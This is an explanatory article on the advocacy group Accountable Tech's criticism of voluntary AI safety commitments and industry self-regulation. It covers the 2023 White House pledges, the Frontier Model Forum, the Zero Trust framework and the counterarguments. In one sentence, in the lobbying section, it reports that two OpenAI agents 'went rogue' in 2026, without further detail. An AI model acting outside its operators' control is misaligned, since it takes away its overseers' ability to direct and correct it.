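# Accountable Tech's opposition to AI industry self-regulation and voluntary commitments

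## What the companies promised in July 2023 and how Accountable Tech responded

Accountable Tech was a US nonprofit that campaigned from 2020 to 2025 for legal limits on large technology companies. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies building artificial intelligence (AI) had made eight promises about safety, security and public trust, none of them legally binding. Accountable Tech applauded the promises the same day but said they could not replace law. Its position was part of an older argument about how far technology companies should set and police their own rules.

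Nicole Gill and Jesse Lehrich co-founded Accountable Tech, and Gill was its executive director. According to its *About Our Impact*, the group launched in May 2020 and worked first on election misinformation, with a roadmap of changes that social media platforms could make before that year's presidential vote. In June 2020 it called Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, a "sham" for avoiding accountability. It then turned to surveillance advertising, which collects people's personal data and uses it to target ads at them. Common Dreams' *Dozens of Advocacy Groups Launch Coalition to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2021) reported that Accountable Tech and the American Economic Liberties Project had organised a coalition of more than three dozen groups. In a poll Accountable Tech commissioned, 81 percent of respondents favoured a ban and 63 percent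 supported breaking up companies like Facebook and Google, according to its *This Group Wants to ‘Ban Surveillance Advertising’* (2021).

In 2022, Accountable Tech ran an experiment to test whether Google was keeping its pledge to protect the privacy of people seeking abortions. The group reported that Google still kept location data and search queries for abortion clinics. In 2025, Gill told supporters in *A message from Accountable Tech* that the group would wind down and put its efforts behind Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition. Accountable Tech posted the news on Bluesky on 14 August 2025.

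### Promises, codes and laws

Self-regulation here means that companies set the rules for their own conduct and check their own compliance. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Lawyers usually class both as soft law, which covers codes, pledges and guidance that influence conduct without legal force. Under binding regulation, a legislature or agency writes the rules, and someone outside the company can punish violations.

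The White House commitments don't fit neatly into any one of these categories. They were soft law because they were voluntary, but a government had negotiated them, so the companies did not write the terms alone. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In that respect, they looked a lot like self-regulation.

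*Busy Week in AI* (2023), by the law firm Proskauer, observes that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, might investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. Any penalty would then come from existing law on deceptive practices, which would be harder to apply to a company that broke a promise and said nothing about it. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT), was slightly more positive. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) credits the promises with "some measure of accountability" while binding rules moved slowly through government.

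### The eight promises

The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under safety, the companies promised to:

- test their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination;
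- share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for developing common standards.

Under security, they promised to:

- protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which anyone who obtains them can run) against hackers and insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.

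Under trust, they promised to:

- develop watermarks or other marks of origin, so that people can tell when audio or visual content comes from AI;
- publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, and effects on fairness and bias;
- give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

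The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group. Eight more joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

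Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or opened a bounty programme, but it is hard to say what would break the promise to help with society's greatest challenges. Under the testing promise, probably the most important of the eight, the companies agreed to look for dangers and publish what they responsibly could. The promise set no pass mark and did not commit them to holding back a model that did badly.

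The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended to keep the promises in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Which models counted

Under a scope clause, the July promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as the frontier, and a model had to be more powerful than every released model to count. This excluded GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model and the best general-purpose system on the market.

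The commitments therefore did not cover any system at or below GPT-4's level of capability, as Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in comments published three days after the announcement (CNAS, 2023). Fist also considered frontier models an important category to regulate. One sensible reason to single them out is that nobody yet knows what the next, stronger model can do. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O’Brien treated the explicit focus on the frontier as a notable feature of the deal.

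Still, the clause limited the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, which are most of the ones specific enough to check. It did not limit the promises on information sharing, research on societal risks, and beneficial uses. Of these, only the information-sharing promise contained a concrete task, which was to join or found a forum.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the frontier in July 2023 or to the frontier at the time of each release. Suppose that in 2024 a company released a model somewhat better than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's newest. The commitments would cover that model under the first reading but not the second. Under the second reading, a company that always stayed in second place would never have had to red-team anything under the deal. The list of named models favours the first reading but isn't conclusive.

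The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September for the second round of signatories, added a clause that compared new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This widened the commitments, because a company far behind OpenAI now had to apply them to its next model that surpassed its existing best, whatever its rivals had released. GPT-4 would still have been excluded, because the new clause, like the old one, covered only future models.

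Other edits in September loosened the wording. Companies would carry out red-teaming and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The mention of contracts seems to matter most, because companies help write their own contracts.

### The Frontier Model Forum

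On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded an industry body, which met their promise to establish or join a forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the joint announcement, lists four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against society's greatest challenges. Its examples for the last aim (climate change, early cancer detection, cyber threats) also appear in the White House text.

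Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a "strong commitment" to making them safe, and were willing to take part in joint work. The Forum defined a frontier model as a large model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Few organisations could meet that test in 2023. The announcement named no outsider to judge whether an applicant's commitment was strong enough. The founding companies planned to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design and to appoint an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but they would settle the charter, governance and funding themselves, and an executive board would lead the work.

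This makes the Forum the closer of the two arrangements to self-regulation. But at its founding it had no code of conduct for members and no way to punish them, so Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) overstated its role by calling it the companies' "own regulatory body".

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, was quick to criticize the commitments, telling Marketplace that relying on AI developers to understand the harms of their own models was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. Chowdhury wanted a body independent of the companies that included governments and civil society, but called any attempt at collaboration "a step in the right direction". Chowdhury's model was partly Facebook's Oversight Board, because it had a separate trust and its decisions were enforceable. Accountable Tech had dismissed that board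 as a sham three years earlier, so critics of self-regulation did not agree on what would be an acceptable alternative.

In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) treated the Forum as a possible lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that regulators would always know less than the companies about how a system works, and that policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence. PYMNTS reported in *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* that sceptics had told the Financial Times the Forum was a way to avoid stronger government regulation.

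None of this criticism came from Accountable Tech. The group appears to have made no public statement about the Forum at all.

### Three documents from Accountable Tech

Accountable Tech (2023) first addressed AI self-regulation on 7 July 2023, two weeks before the White House deal, when it answered a request for comments from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most of the comment concerns elections. The group feared that tools already on the market, including ChatGPT, DALL-E and Midjourney, would flood the 2024 campaign with convincing fakes. It wrote that the rise of the technology giants had shown "the failure of self-regulation", and it warned against industry calls to go slowly on legislation. One of its examples was Kent Walker of Google, who had praised being "a little incremental". Walker also spoke for Google at the launch of the Forum later that month.

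In the comment, the group mainly asked for enforcement of existing law and new executive action, including an FTC ban on surveillance advertising. But it also wanted the administration to "push industry leaders to commit" to a set of standards. Lambe (2023), in *Addressing the Disinformation Dangers of Generative AI*, a staff post summarising the comment, listed this among the steps the administration could take without waiting for Congress. These standards overlap considerably with the companies' commitments, though nothing indicates that the comment shaped the deal.

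| What Accountable Tech wanted companies to commit to (7 July) | What the companies promised (21 July) |
|---|---|
| Datasheets describing the data used to train and evaluate models | Nothing on training data |
| Model cards or system cards setting out uses, caveats and safeguards | Public reports on abilities, limits and uses, for new models in scope |
| Watermarks on all AI-made or heavily altered video, images and audio | Watermarks or other marks of origin, for new systems in scope, with an exception for content that nobody would mistake for real |
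| Risk assessments before release, with mitigation and public reporting | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts, with published results where responsible |
| Yearly impact assessments after release, with independent audits | No audits; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |

Accountable Tech was worried about tools that people were already using, but the scope clause limited the watermarking promise to future systems more powerful than the existing frontier. Midjourney did not sign the commitments in any of the three rounds.

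Gill responded to the deal on 21 July in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023). Gill applauded the administration and called independent testing, watermarks, public reporting and more research on risk "important first steps", but said voluntary safeguards were "no substitute for comprehensive executive and legislative action". The White House agreed, at least officially. Gill went further by placing the burden of proof on companies, which should have to show that a product is safe before they deploy it. The deal asked them only to test. Gill ended by warning that Big Tech had often said one thing and done another.

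EPIC (2023), which later partnered with Accountable Tech on a policy framework, responded similarly that day. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said she appreciated the administration's effort but that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She called on Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable guardrails.

Ten days later, on 31 July, Accountable Tech (2023) took a slightly harder tone in a comment to a working group of the president's council of science advisers. It repeated the praise and the reservation almost word for word, but now called the safeguards "lowest-common-denominator". It didn't explain the phrase, which presumably means that commitments signed by seven rival companies can go no further than the least willing of them accepts. Accountable Tech also asked for outright bans on some uses of AI, such as spreading deepfake sexual images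 of people without their consent or deceiving voters to keep them from the polls. The comment does not mention the Forum, which was then five days old.

Accountable Tech opposed voluntary promises only as a replacement for law. It had asked for some before the deal and welcomed those the companies made. On 31 July it still wanted the White House to persuade AI developers, platforms and publishers to adopt common watermarking standards. Asking for more promises was in some tension with the group's own view that the companies habitually break them. Its 7 July comment eased that tension by asking companies to promise independent audits, so that outsiders could check their conduct. The deal included no such audits, and the group did not mention their absence in its 21 July statement or its 31 July comment.

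## The argument that companies should not write their own rules

Accountable Tech made its fullest case on 10 August 2023, when it published a policy framework called Zero Trust AI Governance with EPIC and the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group. The DEF CON hacker convention, where leading companies had agreed at the White House's urging to let the public test their models, was about to open in Las Vegas. In the press release from Accountable Tech (2023), Lehrich called it a "fiction" that AI is too complex and changes too quickly for governments to regulate, and that "we should entrust Big Tech to write their own rules".

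OpenAI was publicly asking Congress for regulation, but the groups complained that the arrangements AI companies favoured would still leave the companies in charge. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC who helped write the framework, wanted to "flip the premise that companies can and should be trusted to regulate themselves", according to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*.

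The argument is spread across the framework, a memo to lawmakers and an opinion article by Gill. In rough outline, it is that the companies have broken earlier promises, that competition pushes them to release products early, and that they lobby against strict rules while praising regulation in public. On this view, nobody can properly enforce a scheme that depends on voluntary compliance or on audits the companies run. The government should therefore enforce existing law now, add bright-line rules (which plainly permit or forbid something and leave little to judgement), and make companies prove their systems are safe.

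### The record of broken promises

Accountable Tech issued its memo *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate’s first AI Insight Forum* on 12 September 2023, the day eight more companies signed the White House commitments. The Senate was about to hold the forum, a closed-door meeting with technology executives. The memo listed promises that the group believed Facebook, Google and OpenAI had broken, though some of the cases are much stronger than others.

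The Google case is the strongest. In July 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, Google promised that if its systems identified a visit to an abortion clinic or similar place, it would soon delete the entry from the user's Location History. Accountable Tech's *Despite Promises, Google Continues to Track and Retain Location Data* (2023) describes a test on 24 March 2023 with two iPhones and an Android phone. The testers searched Google Maps for abortion clinics and travelled to the Planned Parenthood nearest Capitol Hill. On 11 April, Google still had the searches and a detailed record of the trip.

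One trip is weak evidence, but Washington Post reporters who visited clinics in California and Florida also found that Google did not delete the data "in any consistent way", according to IAPP's *Google found to inconsistently delete location data for abortion clinic visits*. In January 2024, Accountable Tech published the results of eight more trials in seven states. Google had kept location data in about half of them, which the group called an improvement. Gizmodo reported that the records no longer named the clinic but still clearly indicated a clinic visit.

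Accountable Tech overstated one part of this. Google's promise covered location records, not searches, so Google did not break it by keeping the searches. The promise also applied only to visits that Google's systems identified. After the group's first test, in 2022, Google said one clinic visit had not been deleted because of what its systems had detected, according to Jezebel's *Google Isn’t Deleting Users’ Abortion-Related Data, Despite Post-Roe Promise*. This condition means outsiders can rarely prove a breach, because Google might have failed to identify any visit it did not delete. Accountable Tech had already complained that Google never explained which places counted or how it would recognise them.

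The Facebook case depends more on interpretation. Accountable Tech quoted a pledge to "reduce the spread of viral misinformation and fake accounts" and dated it to 2020, though the memo's link leads to a Facebook post from October 2019. The group claimed that Facebook had since cut its election teams by 80 percent. Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* traces this figure to the New York Times, which reported that an election team in 2020 had included more than 300 people from across the company. The Times said roughly 60 people later worked "primarily" on elections, while others split their time. The two numbers may not be comparable, since the 300 could also have included people with other duties. Meta disputed the figure and said it would draw hundreds of employees from 40 other teams to monitor the 2022 midterms, according to WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts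 as midterms loom*.

The memo also cites 650,000 Facebook posts attacking the legitimacy of the 2020 election. ProPublica and the Washington Post found them by searching more than 18 million posts in 27,000 public political groups. The count is almost certainly too low, because they left out comments, private groups and individual profiles. But Facebook had no policy against attacking the election's legitimacy, so many of these posts broke none of its rules. The same investigation contains better evidence of a broken pledge. A Facebook task force removed nearly 400 groups before the vote, but the company disbanded the team behind the task force on 2 December 2020, and removals stayed slow until the week of the Capitol riot. Meta denied downgrading the work and said it had moved it into a larger team.

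Only the OpenAI case is about AI. It concerned OpenAI's own usage policy from March 2023, which banned campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. Accountable Tech listed the case as a failure "despite recent voluntary commitments", which a reader in September 2023 would have taken to mean the White House deal, but none of the eight promises in that deal concerned campaign messages. In August, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, and ChatGPT wrote one, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Kim Malfacini of OpenAI replied that the company was trying not to block legitimate content by accident, and conceded that enforcement would be hard. OpenAI had enforced the policy at least once, according to Semafor, when it stopped a pitch by FiscalNote,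 a Washington company, to use ChatGPT in politics.

Enforcement was still inconsistent three years later. In the summer of 2026, the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write fundraising texts aimed at mothers, but ChatGPT refused the same prompt weeks later, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, and two said in their filings that they had used them for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. In October, OpenAI set up a "war room" to watch for misuse during the midterms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

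The memo is obviously weak evidence of how often such promises fail, because it lists only failures and its cases involve three of the fifteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by that day. But in all three cases, reporters or campaigners uncovered the problem, and they had to run their own tests or obtain data and internal documents to do it. The public therefore has no good way of knowing which promises companies keep, even if they keep most of them.

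The memo also includes a YouTube case that only partly supports the group's argument. In 2019 Google's YouTube faced a $170 million fine for illegally collecting children's data, and it agreed to stop showing personalised ads on children's videos. Four years later, researchers found evidence that Google was still targeting children. If they were right, the case is evidence that legal penalties of that size can fail to change a company's conduct, as promises can. Google said that ads for adults on children's videos were useful because parents were watching. Accountable Tech called this a direct contradiction of the promise, but it may not be, since a company can show the same ad to every viewer without personalising it.

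### Competition and lobbying

Even a company that means to keep its promises faces pressure from competitors. In Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), the three groups described a "toxic arms race" in which companies rush out unsafe products to keep the advantage of being first. Sarah Myers West, managing director of AI Now, said in the release that companies were putting AI into wide commercial use "before they're ready", and called for measures that would change their incentives.

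The groups also accused industry leaders of calling for regulation in public while "privately lobbying against meaningful accountability measures". Gill had made a similar charge that May in a Fast Company article, Accountable Tech's *Is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman the new Mark Zuckerberg?* (2023), and criticised Congress for welcoming Altman with a "bipartisan steak dinner". Accountable Tech's *ChatGPT Could Leave Europe, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2023) quotes Gill as writing that lawmakers seemed ready to "trust Altman to self-regulate under the guise of 'innovation'".

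Altman had just asked for what was, on its face, the opposite of self-regulation. On 16 May 2023 he told Congress that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*) and proposed a federal agency that would license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). IBM's witness opposed a new agency (Axios, 2023). Gill's warning makes more sense as a prediction that the warm reception would produce no law, and that prediction was right. In *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026), Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after the 2023 testimony, and that it never did.

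The best evidence of private lobbying came out a month after Gill's article. Perrigo (2023) obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, when the EU was drafting its AI Act, and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and should be exempt from the Act's strictest requirements. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not include the amendment. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views.

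This clearly shows lobbying, but hypocrisy is harder to establish. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and a company can consistently support licences for the most powerful models and oppose strict duties for every general-purpose one. Altman's remarks in London in May 2023 are more damaging. Days after asking Congress for regulation, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the warning.

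Fortune (2023) reported that all the executives at the September 2023 forum raised their hands when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked whether government needed to regulate AI, and that within a week the industry was warning that regulation would stifle innovation. When a senator asked Altman in May 2025 whether the industry could regulate itself, he said that some policy was good "but it's easy for it to go too far" (Axios, 2025).

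By 2026 the industry had split over regulation. Altman supported legislation to slow AI development after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Semafor also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition by 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, found the industry's divisions reflected in the midterm races, on which supporters and opponents of AI spent tens of millions of dollars.

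Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was unimpressed by this turn. In comments published by the institute, Kak said that public fear had made it untenable to oppose all regulation, so each company was trying to put itself "in the driver's seat". That may be true, but if opposing a bill is obstruction and supporting one is capture, nothing a company does could count in its favour. A fairer test would be whether a company backs a bill specific enough to impose a burden on it.

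The petition does support the groups' claim about competition, though. A company that asks for a law to slow everyone down is presumably unwilling to slow down alone, which it would have to do under a voluntary promise.

### Who does the checking

The framework argues that self-regulation will fail, and so will any legal regime that relies on voluntary compliance or hands key parts of the process to industry. This argument is mainly about audits. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit, a contractor hired by the company carries out a second-party audit, and someone independent of the company carries out a third-party audit. By these definitions, the red-teaming in the White House commitments looks like mostly first- and second-party work, because the companies promised to use their own staff and outside experts they would choose themselves.

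Such schemes can sometimes be enforced, and the framework claims only that they "undercut regulators' ability to properly enforce" the law. Listed companies, for example, prepare their own financial accounts and pay the firms that audit them. This works tolerably well because executives have a legal duty to report honestly and can go to prison for lying. But the comparison gives AI companies little support. Congress created a regulator for auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed, whereas AI auditors in 2023 had neither a regulator nor settled standards.

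The framework also relies on annual audits after a system's release. Third parties with full access to the system's data and API (the interface through which other software uses it) would audit its effects on civil rights and privacy. The framework does not specify who would choose and pay these auditors. If the company did both, the auditors would be hard to distinguish from second-party contractors.

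Another objection is that only the companies know enough to write sensible rules. In Semafor's *AI titans influencing regulation*, one contributor argued that governments "often don't know what questions to ask" and that rules written without industry's expertise could do harm. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, West had called a version of this objection "a convenient narrative" that takes accountability away from the people the public gave it to. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the Semafor contributor also wanted government to regulate urgently, and Accountable Tech could accept companies as a source of evidence so long as somebody else made the decision, as already happens in drug regulation.

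### Existing law and bright-line rules

The framework's first step requires no new statute. The groups wanted agencies to apply discrimination, consumer protection and competition law to AI. They also wanted policymakers to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI. "The harms from recklessly implemented AI are happening right now," Winters said in the release.

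The Google case tested this approach. In January 2024, EPIC (2024) cited Accountable Tech's research in a complaint to the FTC about Google's broken promise. It asked the agency to investigate "unfair and deceptive trade practices", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Tracker to Abortion Clinics Spurs Complaint to FTC*. But EPIC could complain only after someone had documented the breach, 18 months after the promise, and the FTC still had to decide whether to act. The framework itself described enforcement agencies as "under-resourced".

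That is partly why the groups also wanted bright-line rules, which take fewer resources to enforce. These would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. Such blunt rules will sometimes ban things they shouldn't. The ban on emotion recognition extends to any use of biometrics to infer psychological states, which might include a car camera that detects when a driver is losing concentration. Blunt rules can also be easy to evade. A manager who clicks "approve" on every automated dismissal has arguably made the process less than fully automated. The groups seem to have accepted some of these problems because, in their view, complex rules favour the companies with the most lawyers.

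Most of these bans concern particular uses of AI and would barely affect the developers who signed the White House commitments. One proposal would severely affect some of them by forbidding the dominant cloud computing providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) from owning or having a stake in large-scale commercial AI. Google would have to separate its AI models from its cloud business, and Microsoft would presumably have to give up its investment in OpenAI. The groups wanted to calm the race by removing the companies best placed to profit from it. It isn't clear that this would work. If competition drives early release, replacing a few giants with more independent rivals could make the problem worse.

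### The burden of proof and the comparison with drugs

The framework's most ambitious demand is that companies prove, at every stage from development onwards, that their systems are not harmful. As things stood, a company could release a model when it liked, and a regulator or an injured user had to show that the model had done harm. The proposal to reverse this was based on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States.

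A drug company first screens compounds and tests promising ones on animals. It then applies to the FDA for permission to run three phases of trials on people. If those go well, it applies again to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. After approval, the company must label the drug, disclose side effects and monitor what happens, and it needs further approval for any significant change.

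The authors did not want to copy all of this. They wrote that the comparison was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" and that AI governance had to be faster and more flexible. Winters likewise told CyberScoop that the group was not endorsing a new regulator. The framework would let regulators demand more tests "before approval" and have companies publish their documents in a federal database after approval, but it does not name an agency to grant that approval. The authors had also listed industry's request for a new agency among its delaying tactics, which made it awkward to ask for one themselves.

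The standard of proof is another difficulty. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits and approves some drugs with severe side effects because the diseases they treat are worse. Taken literally, a rule that AI systems must be "not harmful" would be stricter than drug regulation, and probably no widely used product could meet it.

The comparison works best for AI with a single job. The framework's examples include a tool that looks for early signs of disease and a system that screens job applicants. A regulator could ask how often the first misses a tumour, or whether the second rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and could refuse approval if the results were poor. The third example is a general-purpose language model. The framework calls for "substantially different testing" of such models but doesn't describe it.

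A general-purpose model has no single intended use. A developer might test its model on 500 tasks, from tutoring to tax advice, and find no serious problem, but users will try thousands of others on the first day. The developer could seek approval for only those 500, as a drug company does for particular diseases, but patients usually get powerful drugs through a doctor, while people use chatbots directly. Putting the burden on whoever applies the model to a risky task would be more practical, but Microsoft and Google took that position in Europe, and it would free the developer from most of the duty that the framework is meant to impose.

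A narrower test seems more workable. A regulator could list a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and require the developer to show before release that the model stays below a set level on each. This would make the testing in the White House commitments a condition of release. Passing would not prove the model harmless, since tests can miss abilities that users later discover. The test would also leave out most of the everyday harms that Accountable Tech cared about, such as scams and election fakes.

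The framework's detailed requirements are less strict than its headline principle. Companies would document how they identify "reasonably foreseeable harms", propose ways to reduce them "where that is possible", and show that the system works as advertised. A developer of a general-purpose model could do all this without listing every use. But "reasonably foreseeable" is a matter of judgement, so a regulator would have to argue with the company about what it should have foreseen, and the company would know far more about the model. Updates would make this harder, because developers change their models much more often than drug companies change their drugs. OpenAI had asked the EU to let providers make quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first. The request is reasonable, but a regulator that granted it would need a way to tell a safety fix from a new product.

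## The case for voluntary commitments and the answers to it

Supporters also favored starting with voluntary commitments because AI changes quickly and regulators know less about it than the companies do. Their arguments address Accountable Tech's position, but hardly any of them were replying to the group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and Thierer, who wrote *Comments of the R Street Institute* for that free-market think tank, sent their views to a federal agency before the Zero Trust framework came out. The Blaze's *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on 'unaccountable Big Tech'* did respond to the framework, but its headline attacked the group's politics and funding.

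### Speed

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, welcomed the White House deal because governments can write and revise soft law much faster than statutes. The Chamber likewise wanted a flexible, voluntary framework, arguing that AI changes too quickly for governments to manage alone. More recently, Kent Walker of Google said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that a law can fix a rule in place for years, while new models arrive every few months (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

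The commitments support the point. The White House revised them within eight weeks, and Congress could hardly have amended a statute that quickly. But officials and companies can weaken such a text as quickly as they can improve it. Some of the September edits loosened the wording, and nobody had to vote on them.

Accountable Tech answered that much of the necessary law already existed. In its July 2023 comment, it pointed out that federal statutes forbid schemes to stop people voting, regardless of the tools used. A federal jury had recently convicted a man who conspired to send thousands of people false voting instructions through social media. Prosecutors could bring the same charge against someone who used a chatbot to write the messages. Walker partly agreed, saying the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency" and that new policy should fill gaps in existing law, according to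 The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’* (2023).

Enforcing existing law works well against conduct that is already illegal. It does much less about the dangers at the centre of the White House commitments, because no federal statute in 2023 generally required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Accountable Tech also conceded that regulators had "a limited toolkit" against AI threats to democracy and that the laws on foreign interference had large loopholes. Voluntary commitments could fill such gaps sooner than Congress could pass legislation.

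Companies may not use that speed. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, supports a body in which AI companies help write binding rules under government supervision, but expects that, without pressure, it would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. Thomas therefore proposes that the supervising agency be able to set a deadline and write the rule itself if the industry fails to. The 2023 deal had no such deadline, although the White House was already preparing an executive order.

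### Expertise

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum argued that the companies building the most advanced models were well placed to work out how to make them safe. Their joint announcement described plans for a public library of tests and secure channels for sharing information about risks. If one developer discovers a way for users to get round its safeguards, rival models may well have the same weakness, and a warning that day would protect far more people than a regulator's report the following year.

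Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. Ee and O'Brien of GovAI, an AI governance research group, thought the White House's endorsement might ease that concern. Tim Fist said in the comments published by CNAS that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models. Promises from so few companies could therefore cover most of the field.

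These are good reasons for companies to supply knowledge, but not for them to decide the rules. How often a model gives useful help with a dangerous task is a technical question, but the acceptable rate depends on how much risk the public should bear. The developer is a poor judge of that because it makes money from the release.

In practice, the two roles are hard to separate, because whoever designs a test can largely determine its result. A developer might measure the danger of biological misuse with a written quiz or with a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work. These tests could produce very different results, and a regulator without its own experts might not know which to trust.

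*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examined the assumptions behind five governance proposals, including the Zero Trust framework. Four of the five assumed that government had enough talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. The paper warned that if this was wrong, most of the proposals would need plans for recruiting and keeping staff. The Zero Trust framework gives much of its work to federal agencies that it describes as under-resourced, so it would almost certainly need such a plan.

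Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) instead proposes a private regulator, funded by the industry, that would write binding rules for frontier developers. A government agency would supervise it and could veto its decisions. The proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also proposed such a body, and Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea was gaining support by July.

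One advantage is pay, since Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas admits that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary regulator the same salaries, funding and speed, but it never has, so the expertise argument depends partly on what Congress is willing to fund. To limit the industry's influence, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry.

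Google's plan would go well beyond voluntary commitments, since membership would bring binding duties. It would still fall short of what Accountable Tech wanted, because the Zero Trust framework called for published audits. Under Google's plan, audit reports would go confidentially to the new regulator after companies had a chance to respond to the findings. Accountable Tech had wound down before Google proposed the plan.

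### Waiting for evidence

Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, told a panel in Geneva in May 2023 that AI "clearly" needed regulation but that lawmakers should wait until it caused "real harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023). He said governments had been right to wait until dozens of people died in car accidents before requiring driving licences. Baschuk reported him as saying that once harm appeared, lawmakers should ask what good things a rule would prevent along with the bad. Walker took a milder position, preferring to be "a little incremental" and adjust policy as risks and benefits emerged.

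This argument is serious because legislators who regulate a technology before people use it have to guess what will go wrong, and a rule based on a bad guess may block useful products and protect nobody. But Schwarz had little doubt about what would go wrong. He told the same panel he was confident that bad actors would use AI to cause real damage, and mentioned spammers and elections.

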